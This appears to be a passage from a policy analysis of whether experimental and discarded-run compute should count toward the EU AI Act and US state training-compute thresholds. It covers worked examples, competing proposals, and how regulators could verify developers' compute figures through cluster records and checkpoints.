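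The lower half of the table shows why a multiplier from one company can mislead when applied to another. Olmo 3 would need a multiplier of 8.7 to reach the threshold. Its developers' records give 5.6 in chip-hours and perhaps 3 in operations, so it would stay under the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 would need a multiplier of only 3, but DeepSeek hasn't published how much compute its experiments took.

Developers have released the weights of every model in this table, and providers of open models have more to lose by crossing the threshold. According to the European Commission, providers of models under a free and open-source licence don't have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They lose all three exemptions once the model is classified as having systemic risk.

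A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It bears the burden of proving that its model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models, and the Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. A model like Apertus, which reaches about 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP with a multiplier of 1.58, would have a good case against rivals trained with nearly 50 times as much compute. But the duties apply while the Commission decides. Models already on the EU market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, have until August 2027 to comply.

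### Models just below the American line

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP, and gave a number for 25 of them. Multiplying those numbers shows how many would pass the American threshold:

| Multiplier | Models above 10^26, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| 1 (final run only) | 2 |
| 1.2 | 2 |
| 1.58 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 23 |

Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are already above the 10^26 threshold. Adding 20% changes nothing, because no model on the list falls between 8.3 × 10^25 and 10^26. A multiplier of 1.58 puts GPT-4.5, estimated at 6.4 × 10^25, about 1% over the threshold. GPT-5, which came out after the list, would also cross it based on a newer Epoch estimate of 6.6 × 10^25, quoted in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* A multiplier of 4 adds nine more models, including Llama 4 Behemoth, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B.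 A multiplier of 10 puts nearly every model on the list over the threshold, including the original GPT-4 from 2023.

These changes matter less for companies that already have a model above the threshold. On these estimates, xAI passed it with Grok-3, so a broader count would only make more of its models frontier models, each needing a transparency report on release. Meta and Mistral had no listed model above 10^26, but Meta would have passed the threshold at a multiplier of 4 and Mistral at 10. Most of these models came out before California's law took effect, and Meta and Mistral may have trained larger ones since, so the figures illustrate the effect of a broader count, not any company's current duties.

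The number of models above the line has probably grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with roughly 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high scenario. It counts a model and its post-trained variants as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built on it, count once.

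As more final runs pass the threshold, the legal status of a smaller share of models depends on the counting rule. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) found about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26, the American threshold. If counting experiments had multiplied every developer's total by 10, about 30 models would have been above 10^26, nearly all of them because of the experiments. The paper's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26, so the same multiplier would only double the number above the American threshold. If the number of models changes smoothly between the two thresholds, a multiplier of 4 would raise it from 81 to about 124, and a multiplier of 1.58 would raise it to about 93.

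Neither forecast gives the number of models the laws will actually cover. Kumar and Manning point out that some models are available only outside the EU and the US, and that EU rules can also apply to companies that modify a model.

Public estimates are also too rough to settle close cases. Epoch AI labels a record "Confident" if it should be accurate within a factor of 3, and "Speculative" if the factor is 30. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 in its tests. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of the true 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU line. Epoch also believed that 22 models were under 10^25 but couldn't rule out that they were over it. Outsiders usually can't tell whether an extra 58% would push a model near a line over it.

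### What fits inside the 30% margin

Developers know their own runs much better, and the EU allows their estimates an error of 30% of the reported figure. Suppose a provider reports only its final run, and a court later decides that everything counts. With the four multipliers above, the true total exceeds the report by 20%, 58%, 300% or 900%. Only the 20% addition disappears inside the margin, and it uses up most of the room. The provider's estimate of the final run itself could then be too low by no more than

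1.3 ÷ 1.2 − 1 ≈ 8%

The margin can cover the 58% addition only if the provider reports a figure between the two totals. It runs from 0.7 to 1.3 times the reported figure, so it can cover totals that differ by a factor of up to 1.86. If the final run is 7 × 10^24 and the full total is 1.1 × 10^25, both are within 30% of a reported 9 × 10^24. That figure would be odd to defend, because the provider has to document its assumptions and neither way of counting produces it. It also wouldn't settle the model's class, because the presumption depends on the true total and only one of the two totals is above the threshold. If the full total were four times the final run, no reported figure would be within 30% of both.

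### Three models and one pool of experiments

The tables above apply the same multiplier to every model, which divides a company's experiments among its models in proportion to their final runs. Denain and Wu estimated their ratios for whole companies, and those ratios don't require dividing the experiments this way. An invented example shows how much the totals depend on that choice. A laboratory releases three models in order of size, with final runs of 2, 7 and 11 × 10^24 FLOP, and all three share a pool of experiments that took 12 × 10^24 FLOP. The totals below are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU line is at 10.

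| Method | Small | Medium | Large | Over the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs only | 2 | 7 | 11 | Large |
| Whole pool charged to each model | 14 | 19 | 23 | All three |
| Pool divided in proportion to final runs | 3.2 | 11.2 | 17.6 | Medium and Large |
| Whole pool charged to the first model | 14 | 7 | 11 | Small and Large |

Each method puts a different set of models over the line, although the laboratory's chips did exactly the same work every time.

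Counting the whole pool toward each model gives totals that add up to 56, although the chips performed only 32. This may be reasonable, since each model benefited from all the research. But the pool alone exceeds the threshold, so any model built on it would be covered, however small. The laboratory could also lower its totals just by recording the experiments as three separate projects of 4, one for each model. The totals would then be 6, 11 and 15, and Small would no longer be covered.

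Proportional division keeps the models in order of size, and the totals add up to the work done. But as with equal division, a later model can change an earlier one's status. If the laboratory used the same research for a fourth model with a final run of 20, Medium's total would drop to 9.1, below the threshold.

The last method gives the oddest result, because Small is covered and Medium isn't, although Medium's final run was more than three times as large. The laboratory could avoid this by releasing Large first. Large would take the whole pool and reach 23, but it is over the threshold anyway, and the other two models would stay under. A laboratory without a model that large could assign the pool to a small model that it never puts on the market.

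### A higher bar for companies that modify a model

A broader count can also relieve a company of duties. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model normally becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. If only the original's final run counts, and it took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If everything counts and the multiplier is 1.58, the original's total is 1.42 × 10^25 FLOP and the threshold rises to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

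Suppose a company fine-tunes this model with 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If only final runs count, the company exceeds the threshold for becoming a provider. Its version includes the original weights, so the version's total training compute is 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP and it is presumed to pose a systemic risk. If the original developer's experiments also count, the original model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold and the fine-tuner falls below the threshold for becoming a provider. The duties then fall on the original developer instead of the fine-tuner.

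The bar rises only if the original crosses the EU threshold. Below that threshold, the Commission measures a model's training compute by parameter updates alone, so experiments don't count. For example, if an original's final run used 5 × 10^24, counting everything would bring its total to 7.9 × 10^24. That is still below the threshold, so its bar would stay at 1.7 × 10^24.

This relief could disappear if the fine-tuner's own experiments count too. If counting experiments multiplies the compute of the original model and the modification by the same factor, the ratio between them doesn't change. The fine-tuner's multiplier may well be higher, since Olmo 3's developers used about 12 times as many chip-hours on reinforcement learning overall as on the final reinforcement learning runs. If the same ratio held for operations, a final fine-tuning run of only 4 × 10^23 FLOP would count as 4.8 ×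 10^24 FLOP and exceed the higher threshold.

The modifier also needs to know the original model's total compute. It can often estimate an open model's final run from the published size and token count, but it can't estimate the compute used for experiments that way. If the modifier can neither find nor estimate the total, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. If a developer kept its experimental compute secret, modifiers could therefore face a cutoff of 3.3 × 10^24 instead of 4.7 × 10^24.

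### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Counting experiments can also change which of two models has the larger total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but its total development compute was probably larger.

The explanation is that new methods of post-training for reasoning let OpenAI reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's simplified example, a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched by one that took $20 million and $2 million. But the new methods needed a lot of testing, particularly on large models. The second model would have the higher total cost if the experiments behind it cost over $180 million more than those behind the first.

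Epoch's evidence for the larger total is OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. This evidence is indirect because GPT-5 accounts for only part of that spending.

The first half of the comparison has become less certain as well. Epoch's newer estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is slightly higher than the 6.4 × 10^25 it listed for GPT-4.5 in 2025. With estimates this rough, a 3% difference is weak evidence of which final run was larger. Both estimates are below the American threshold, and adding 58% to each would put both above it. If GPT-5's share of the experiments was larger, as Epoch thinks, some counting rules would also make GPT-5 a frontier model but not GPT-4.5.

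## Should experiments count, and could a regulator check?

Regulators use training compute as an early indicator of what a model can do. Much of the dispute over experiments is about whether counting them would make that indicator more accurate. The rest is about whether developers could evade the rule unnoticed, which would make even an accurate rule of little use.

### Arguments for leaving experiments out

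The usual case for exclusion comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* (2024), a brief from an association of large AI companies. The Forum recommends leaving out discarded branches because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". Its argument has four steps:

1. A compute threshold stands in for a model's capabilities.
2. Those capabilities depend on the weights.
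3. A discarded run leaves nothing in the weights.
4. Counting it would therefore raise the total without a matching rise in capability.

The third step is the weak one. A discarded run contributes no weights to the released model, but what the developer learned from it may be why the model performs well. Suppose experiments teach a developer to train an equally capable model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the 1.5 × 10^25 its old recipe needed. The final-run count then falls by two-thirds.

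Adding the experiments wouldn't reliably fix the count, though. In this example they would need to have used about 10^25 FLOP to make up the difference, and a discovery can save far more or far less compute than it took to make. FlashAttention took very little compute to develop, while another team could use 10^25 FLOP on ideas that all fail. Researchers would need development totals for a few dozen models to find out which count predicts capability better, and developers haven't published them. If Epoch AI is right about GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, the broader count does better for that one pair.

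Another objection is that when several models share research, a developer's duties would depend on how its bookkeepers divided that research among them, as with the invented laboratory and its three models.

One reply is that accountants divide shared costs all the time, and that many experiments need no dividing because they serve one model, as SmolLM3's full-size tests did. A legislature could count the experiments that a developer runs for one named model and leave out general research. But developers near a threshold would then have a reason to describe their tests as general research. The comparison with accounting is also limited. A company that divides shared costs badly misstates the cost of individual products but still gets its total right, and a correct total doesn't help when a threshold applies to each model separately.

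Anyone who counts experiments because they contributed to the result has to explain where contribution stops. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine a company that uses a model above the threshold to discover a new architecture, then uses that architecture to train a model below the threshold. They ask whether the law should cover the second model because its design came from the first and, if so, whether it should also cover a third model whose design came from the second.

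The most persuasive argument for exclusion is that anyone who knows the method can reproduce the result using only the compute of the final run. Suppose laboratory A uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP on experiments and another 6 × 10^24 on its final run, then publishes its method. Laboratory B repeats only the final run and gets an equally capable and equally dangerous model. If experiments count, A's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, and B's is 6 × 10^24, below it. If A offers its model only through its own servers while B publishes the weights, the law covers A's model, which is easier to withdraw, but not B's.

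There are still reasons to treat A differently. A is the first to reach the new capability, when nobody yet knows what can go wrong with it. If A keeps its recipe secret, there may be no B for some time. A company that can afford to double its compute for experiments can also bear the cost of regulation more easily than one that can't. These are good reasons to place duties on A as a company, but weaker reasons to count more training compute toward its model.

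### Arguments for counting them

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for a broad count, mainly because they expect developers to exploit a narrow one. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Crossing a threshold brings duties that a developer would rather avoid.
2. Developers decide how to organise and describe their own work.
3. If the rule exempts an activity, developers can shift compute into it.
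4. The count will therefore cover less and less of the work behind a model.

Their example is DeepSeek-V3. They call its reported cost of under $6 million misleadingly low because it left out R1, the reasoning model that served as V3's teacher. The example is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek said openly that the figure excluded earlier research, and no legal duty depended on it. R1 was also built on V3's base model, so most of the compute behind the teacher was already in V3's total. If the teacher resembled the released R1, for which post-training took about 20% of the total compute, including it would add roughly a quarter to V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That would bring the total to about 4.1 × 10^24, still well below the EU threshold.

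A developer can exploit an exemption only to the extent that the exempt work can replace work that counts. Distillation allows this, because a developer can put most of its compute into a parent model, which the Commission exempts, and train a small student on the parent's answers. Ablations don't, because the test runs are deleted. A developer that moved half its final run's compute into ablations would end up with a half-trained model. The loophole argument is therefore a good objection to the EU's exemption for parent models but a much weaker one to its treatment of sweeps and ablations, as long as the developer actually discards the weights.

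A broad rule also has a loophole, because it depends on which model the staff had in mind when they ran an experiment, and the only evidence of that may be a project name. A narrow rule depends on whether weights or data passed from one run to another, and such transfers normally leave files behind.

Casper and colleagues also argue that a count of development compute should include rejected versions of a model, because these are "an integral part of the development process". Developers train, test and retrain until a model meets their specification, or train several models and release the best. But earlier research by other people is just as integral, and the paper exempts models and datasets that a developer obtains free from others. It does so for practical reasons, since nobody can trace the compute behind most open resources and everyone has access to them. The same ablation would therefore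 count for the company that ran it but not for a rival that read the results, as with laboratories A and B.

The exemption for open resources has a safeguard that the EU rules lack. Regulators could still count a resource if the developer itself released it shortly before starting work on the model, for example within six months. A company therefore couldn't publish a half-finished base model or a synthetic dataset just to subtract the compute behind it.

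A broad count also needs an exemption for safety work. Suppose a developer has used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and plans to use another 4 × 10^23 on tests for dangerous capabilities. If the tests counted, the total would be 1.01 × 10^25, and the developer could stay below the EU threshold by testing less. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child sexual abuse material from the training data or training a model to refuse criminal requests. The Commission probably does count refusal training, because it updates the model's weights. Developers may pass off ordinary improvements as safety work, so Casper and colleagues would require a written justification that an auditor can check.

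### What "upstream" means

Casper and colleagues changed their position on experiments during 2025. In the February version of their paper, they wanted to count everything a developer spends on a model, "not simply theoretical, proximal, or upstream" work. Upstream work feeds into the final model. They acknowledged that some discarded branches don't feed into it directly, but counted them anyway. The July revision limits the principle to work upstream of the final AI system, but they still object to the Frontier Model Forum's exclusion of discarded branches.

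The two positions conflict if "upstream" includes only work whose weights or data flow into the release, because a discarded branch supplies neither. They are compatible if it also includes work that informs decisions, because a branch that loses a comparison helps developers choose the winner.

On this second reading, a learning-rate sweep would count, and so would the four discarded models when a developer trains five full models and keeps one. A run that crashed and yielded no knowledge would no longer count, although it did in February. The trillion tokens of training that SmolLM3's team lost would be a borderline case, since the team learned only that the random seeds were wrong.

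Read this way, the revised principle is close to the Commission's general rule, which covers all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. The remaining disagreement over experiments is about the Commission's exception for lessons learnt by humans.

### Reporting the work that doesn't count

A regulator could collect figures on experiments without counting them towards the threshold. Casper and colleagues propose that developers file an itemised report, with reasons for each estimate and exemption, much as companies file financial records. An invented report under the EU rules might look like this, in units of 10^24 FLOP:

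| Item | Amount | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, including post-training | 8.2 | Counted |
| Private synthetic data | 0.9 | Counted |
| Steps repeated after crashes | 0.3 | Left out |
| Full-size ablations for this model | 1.1 | Left out |
| Safety tests | 0.1 | Left out |
| Research shared with other models | 4.0 | Left out, listed once for the company |

The counted total is 9.1, below the EU line of 10. Including the repeated steps and ablations would raise it to 10.5. A regulator can see from this report which rules the model's status depends on, and if a court later rejects one of the exclusions, nobody has to reconstruct old records. The developer can list shared research for the whole company instead of dividing it among models.

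The drawback is that the report shows where a company puts its research effort, which competitors would like to know. Timing is also a problem. In the EU, a provider explains its calculation to the Commission when it notifies, but a provider that expects to stay at 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold, doesn't have to notify. So the companies whose exclusions matter most would file nothing. Legislators could set a lower threshold for the report than for the other duties. If development takes at most four times as much compute as the final run, requiring a report for final runs of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP or more would cover every model that could pass 10^25 on a full count.

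Casper and colleagues would also set a threshold for cost, and crossing either the compute or the cost threshold would trigger the duties. With only one threshold, a developer could stay under it by changing where its training text comes from, since generating text with a model takes a lot of compute but little money, while hiring human experts to write it takes money and no compute. A cost threshold also helps when a developer buys data or model access from another company, because the developer knows what it paid but may not know how much compute the seller used. California's vetoed bill would have covered a model only if it exceeded both thresholds.

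### Duties for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the main duties on the company. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is one that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and they suggest that legislators could count only spending on compute.

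They argue, in part, that nobody can define training compute cleanly. They ask whether work should count twice when a run fails and resumes from an earlier checkpoint, and whether compute used on an experimental technique should count if the technique brings no gain. They accept that lawmakers can answer such questions, but worry that states will answer them differently, so that one state's law covers a model and another state's similarly worded law does not. That could happen in California and New York, whose clauses are identical, because New York's new office can issue a rule on the count while California's Department of Technology can only advise.

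They also doubt that training compute will remain a good guide to capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, and such models improve with more computing time per question. Counting experiments wouldn't solve that problem, because this extra computing happens after training.

A spending trigger suits experiments well because money spent on a failed run counts like any other, and nobody has to decide which model it belonged to. Of the companies in Denain and Wu's study, the sample trigger would cover OpenAI but not MiniMax or Z.ai, unless those two spent far more on staff and other research costs than on chips. A company of their size can still train a model near the EU threshold, especially if it follows other people's published recipes. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want company-based rules to be the only ones, and laboratory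 B is a good example of why.

The disputes over what to count wouldn't disappear either. Suppose a company buys chips for $4 billion and keeps them for four years, using them for research 40% of the time. If the research share counts when the company pays, its research spending is $1.6 billion in the first year and nothing afterwards. If the company spreads the cost over the chips' life, its research spending is $0.4 billion a year and never reaches the trigger. But accountants have conventions for this, and auditors already check how companies apply them. No comparable standard exists for compute, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this makes it hard to audit how companies use it.

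### Comparing chip-hours with tokens

A regulator can begin checking a compute figure by calculating it in two ways, from the model's design and from the hardware used. The Frontier Model Forum considers the design-based formula more precise and suggests the hardware method for a first look. The Forum's hardware method doesn't correct for utilisation, so it gives an upper limit, and the regulator need not look further if that limit is below the threshold.

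Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on about 13.3 trillion tokens. The cluster's records show 8,000 H100 chips in use for 50 days, or 9.6 million chip-hours. The ceiling is about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer isn't in the clear. The engineers' logs show a utilisation of 40% while jobs were running. At that rate for the full 50 days, the chips would have performed

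0.4 × 3.42 × 10^25 ≈ 1.37 × 10^25 FLOP

or 5.7 × 10^24 more than the developer reported. There could be an innocent explanation. If the utilisation figure includes recomputed activations, they can account for up to 2.7 × 10^24 of the gap, and 11 days of downtime would explain the rest. But the gap could equally hide a second training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, with about 10 days of downtime making up the difference.

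A gap between the two figures is therefore only a reason for a regulator to ask for the list of jobs. Matching figures prove little, because a developer can run some of the work on another cluster or assume a utilisation that makes them agree. Reporting too few chip-hours for the stated compute is stronger evidence of a mistake. Even at peak speed, 8 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 2.2 million chip-hours on these chips, so a developer that reports fewer has made an error somewhere, unless it trained in a lower-precision format with a higher peak.

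### Records from cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips, and the chips' owners record how many each customer used and for how long. Heim and Koessler point out that cloud companies can verify this usage without seeing confidential details of the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) distinguishes compute accounting, which estimates how much compute a customer used, from workload classification, which works out what the customer used it for.

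The first task is useful even without the second, because a customer's total is an upper limit on any single job. If a customer used 7 × 10^24 FLOP, it can't have trained a model above the EU threshold on that cloud. If it used 4 × 10^25, it might have trained one model with 3 × 10^25, or four with 9 × 10^24 each, or used most of it to answer users' questions.

Customers can also split their work among cloud companies. If three companies each supply 4 × 10^24 FLOP, each would conclude that the customer is far below the EU threshold, although together they supplied 1.2 × 10^25. Someone has to add up the figures, which requires all three to measure compute the same way. If a developer owns its chips, there is no outside supplier for a regulator to ask.

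Cloud totals would be more useful under a rule that counted everything, because a regulator would have less to subtract. But the regulator would still have to remove the computing done for users and assign the rest to particular models, which a cloud provider can't do from the outside. If the trigger were a company's total research compute, the regulator would only have to remove the computing done for users.

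### A pilot that becomes the product

The developer in the chip-hours example might have had something to hide. In March, it trains its planned model on 5 trillion tokens and files the run as a pilot, to test whether training is stable at full size. That takes

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

In May it begins what it calls the main run, on another 13.3 trillion tokens. It reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP and describes the pilot as a discarded experiment from which its staff learned which settings to use. But the main run started from the pilot's last checkpoint, so the pilot counts in full under the Commission's rule on existing weights. The true total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model over the EU threshold.

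A regulator that examined only the main run would find nothing wrong with its size, because the chip-hours and tokens for that job match. The evidence is in how the job began:

| Record from the main run | Fresh start | Continued pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the first weights | Random seed | Checkpoint file |
| Loss at the first step | About 11.8 | Perhaps 2 |
| Optimizer's statistics | Empty | Often loaded from the pilot |
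| Position in the training data | Beginning | Often after the pilot's last token |

The loss is hard to explain away. An untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that comes to

ln(128,000) ≈ 11.8

A model already trained on 5 trillion tokens starts far lower. The last two rows are weaker evidence, because a developer can reset the optimizer or reshuffle the data when continuing a run.

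The developer could falsify its logs. To catch that, an inspector could have the developer repeat the claimed beginning of the run from the stated random seed. Repeating 500 steps of 4 million tokens each takes about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.015% of the main run. The result won't match the first saved checkpoint exactly because of small rounding differences between chips. But if that checkpoint came from a pilot, it will be much better than 500 steps of training can produce.

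The test needs an early checkpoint, but developers routinely delete these to save space, so a missing one isn't evidence of fraud. A regulator that wanted to check would have to tell developers in advance to keep the first and last checkpoints of every run above a certain size, or at least a digital fingerprint of each file.

A full count would remove the motive for this trick, because the pilot's compute would count no matter what the developer called it. That is the best practical argument for Casper and colleagues' position. The developer could still say that the pilot belonged to a different model that it later abandoned, and the regulator would need the same checkpoint records to disprove this.

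A regulator might uncover the pilot most quickly through an employee, because the engineers who launched the main run know which file it loaded. The AI Office now has a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). In California, SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees who assess safety risks, so it may not extend to an engineer who only runs training jobs. That engineer may also not know that the choice of starting file has legal consequences.

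### The Commission's powers and their first use

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to compel companies to answer its questions. The Commission says it can request information, demand access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, impose fines, and restrict or recall a model. It may use these powers where informal discussions with companies aren't enough.

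For a compute count, the power to request information matters most. Evaluating the finished model would show what it can do, and its weights would give the number of parameters, but neither would reveal how many tokens it was trained on or what it started from. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers as well as for not responding. The developer with the pilot would therefore also risk a fine for its answer if it repeated its story in reply to a formal request.

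The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is 30% of turnover at €50 million. A small developer just below the compute threshold therefore risks a larger share of its turnover by hiding a pilot than a large one does.

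The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026). It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Uuk reports that by late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

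Training compute isn't among the subjects Virkkunen named, and there is no public example yet of the Commission using its powers to test a compute figure. The Commission may still have asked about compute indirectly. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, and a company needs a compute count to do that. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties.

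The AI Office has to know which providers to ask before it can challenge a count. A provider that puts its total at 8 × 10^24 FLOP sends no notification, and public estimates are often wrong by more than the gap between that figure and the 10^25 threshold. Unless an employee or a customer complains, the Office would have to request the job list and starting checkpoints from every developer whose final run could plausibly be near the threshold.
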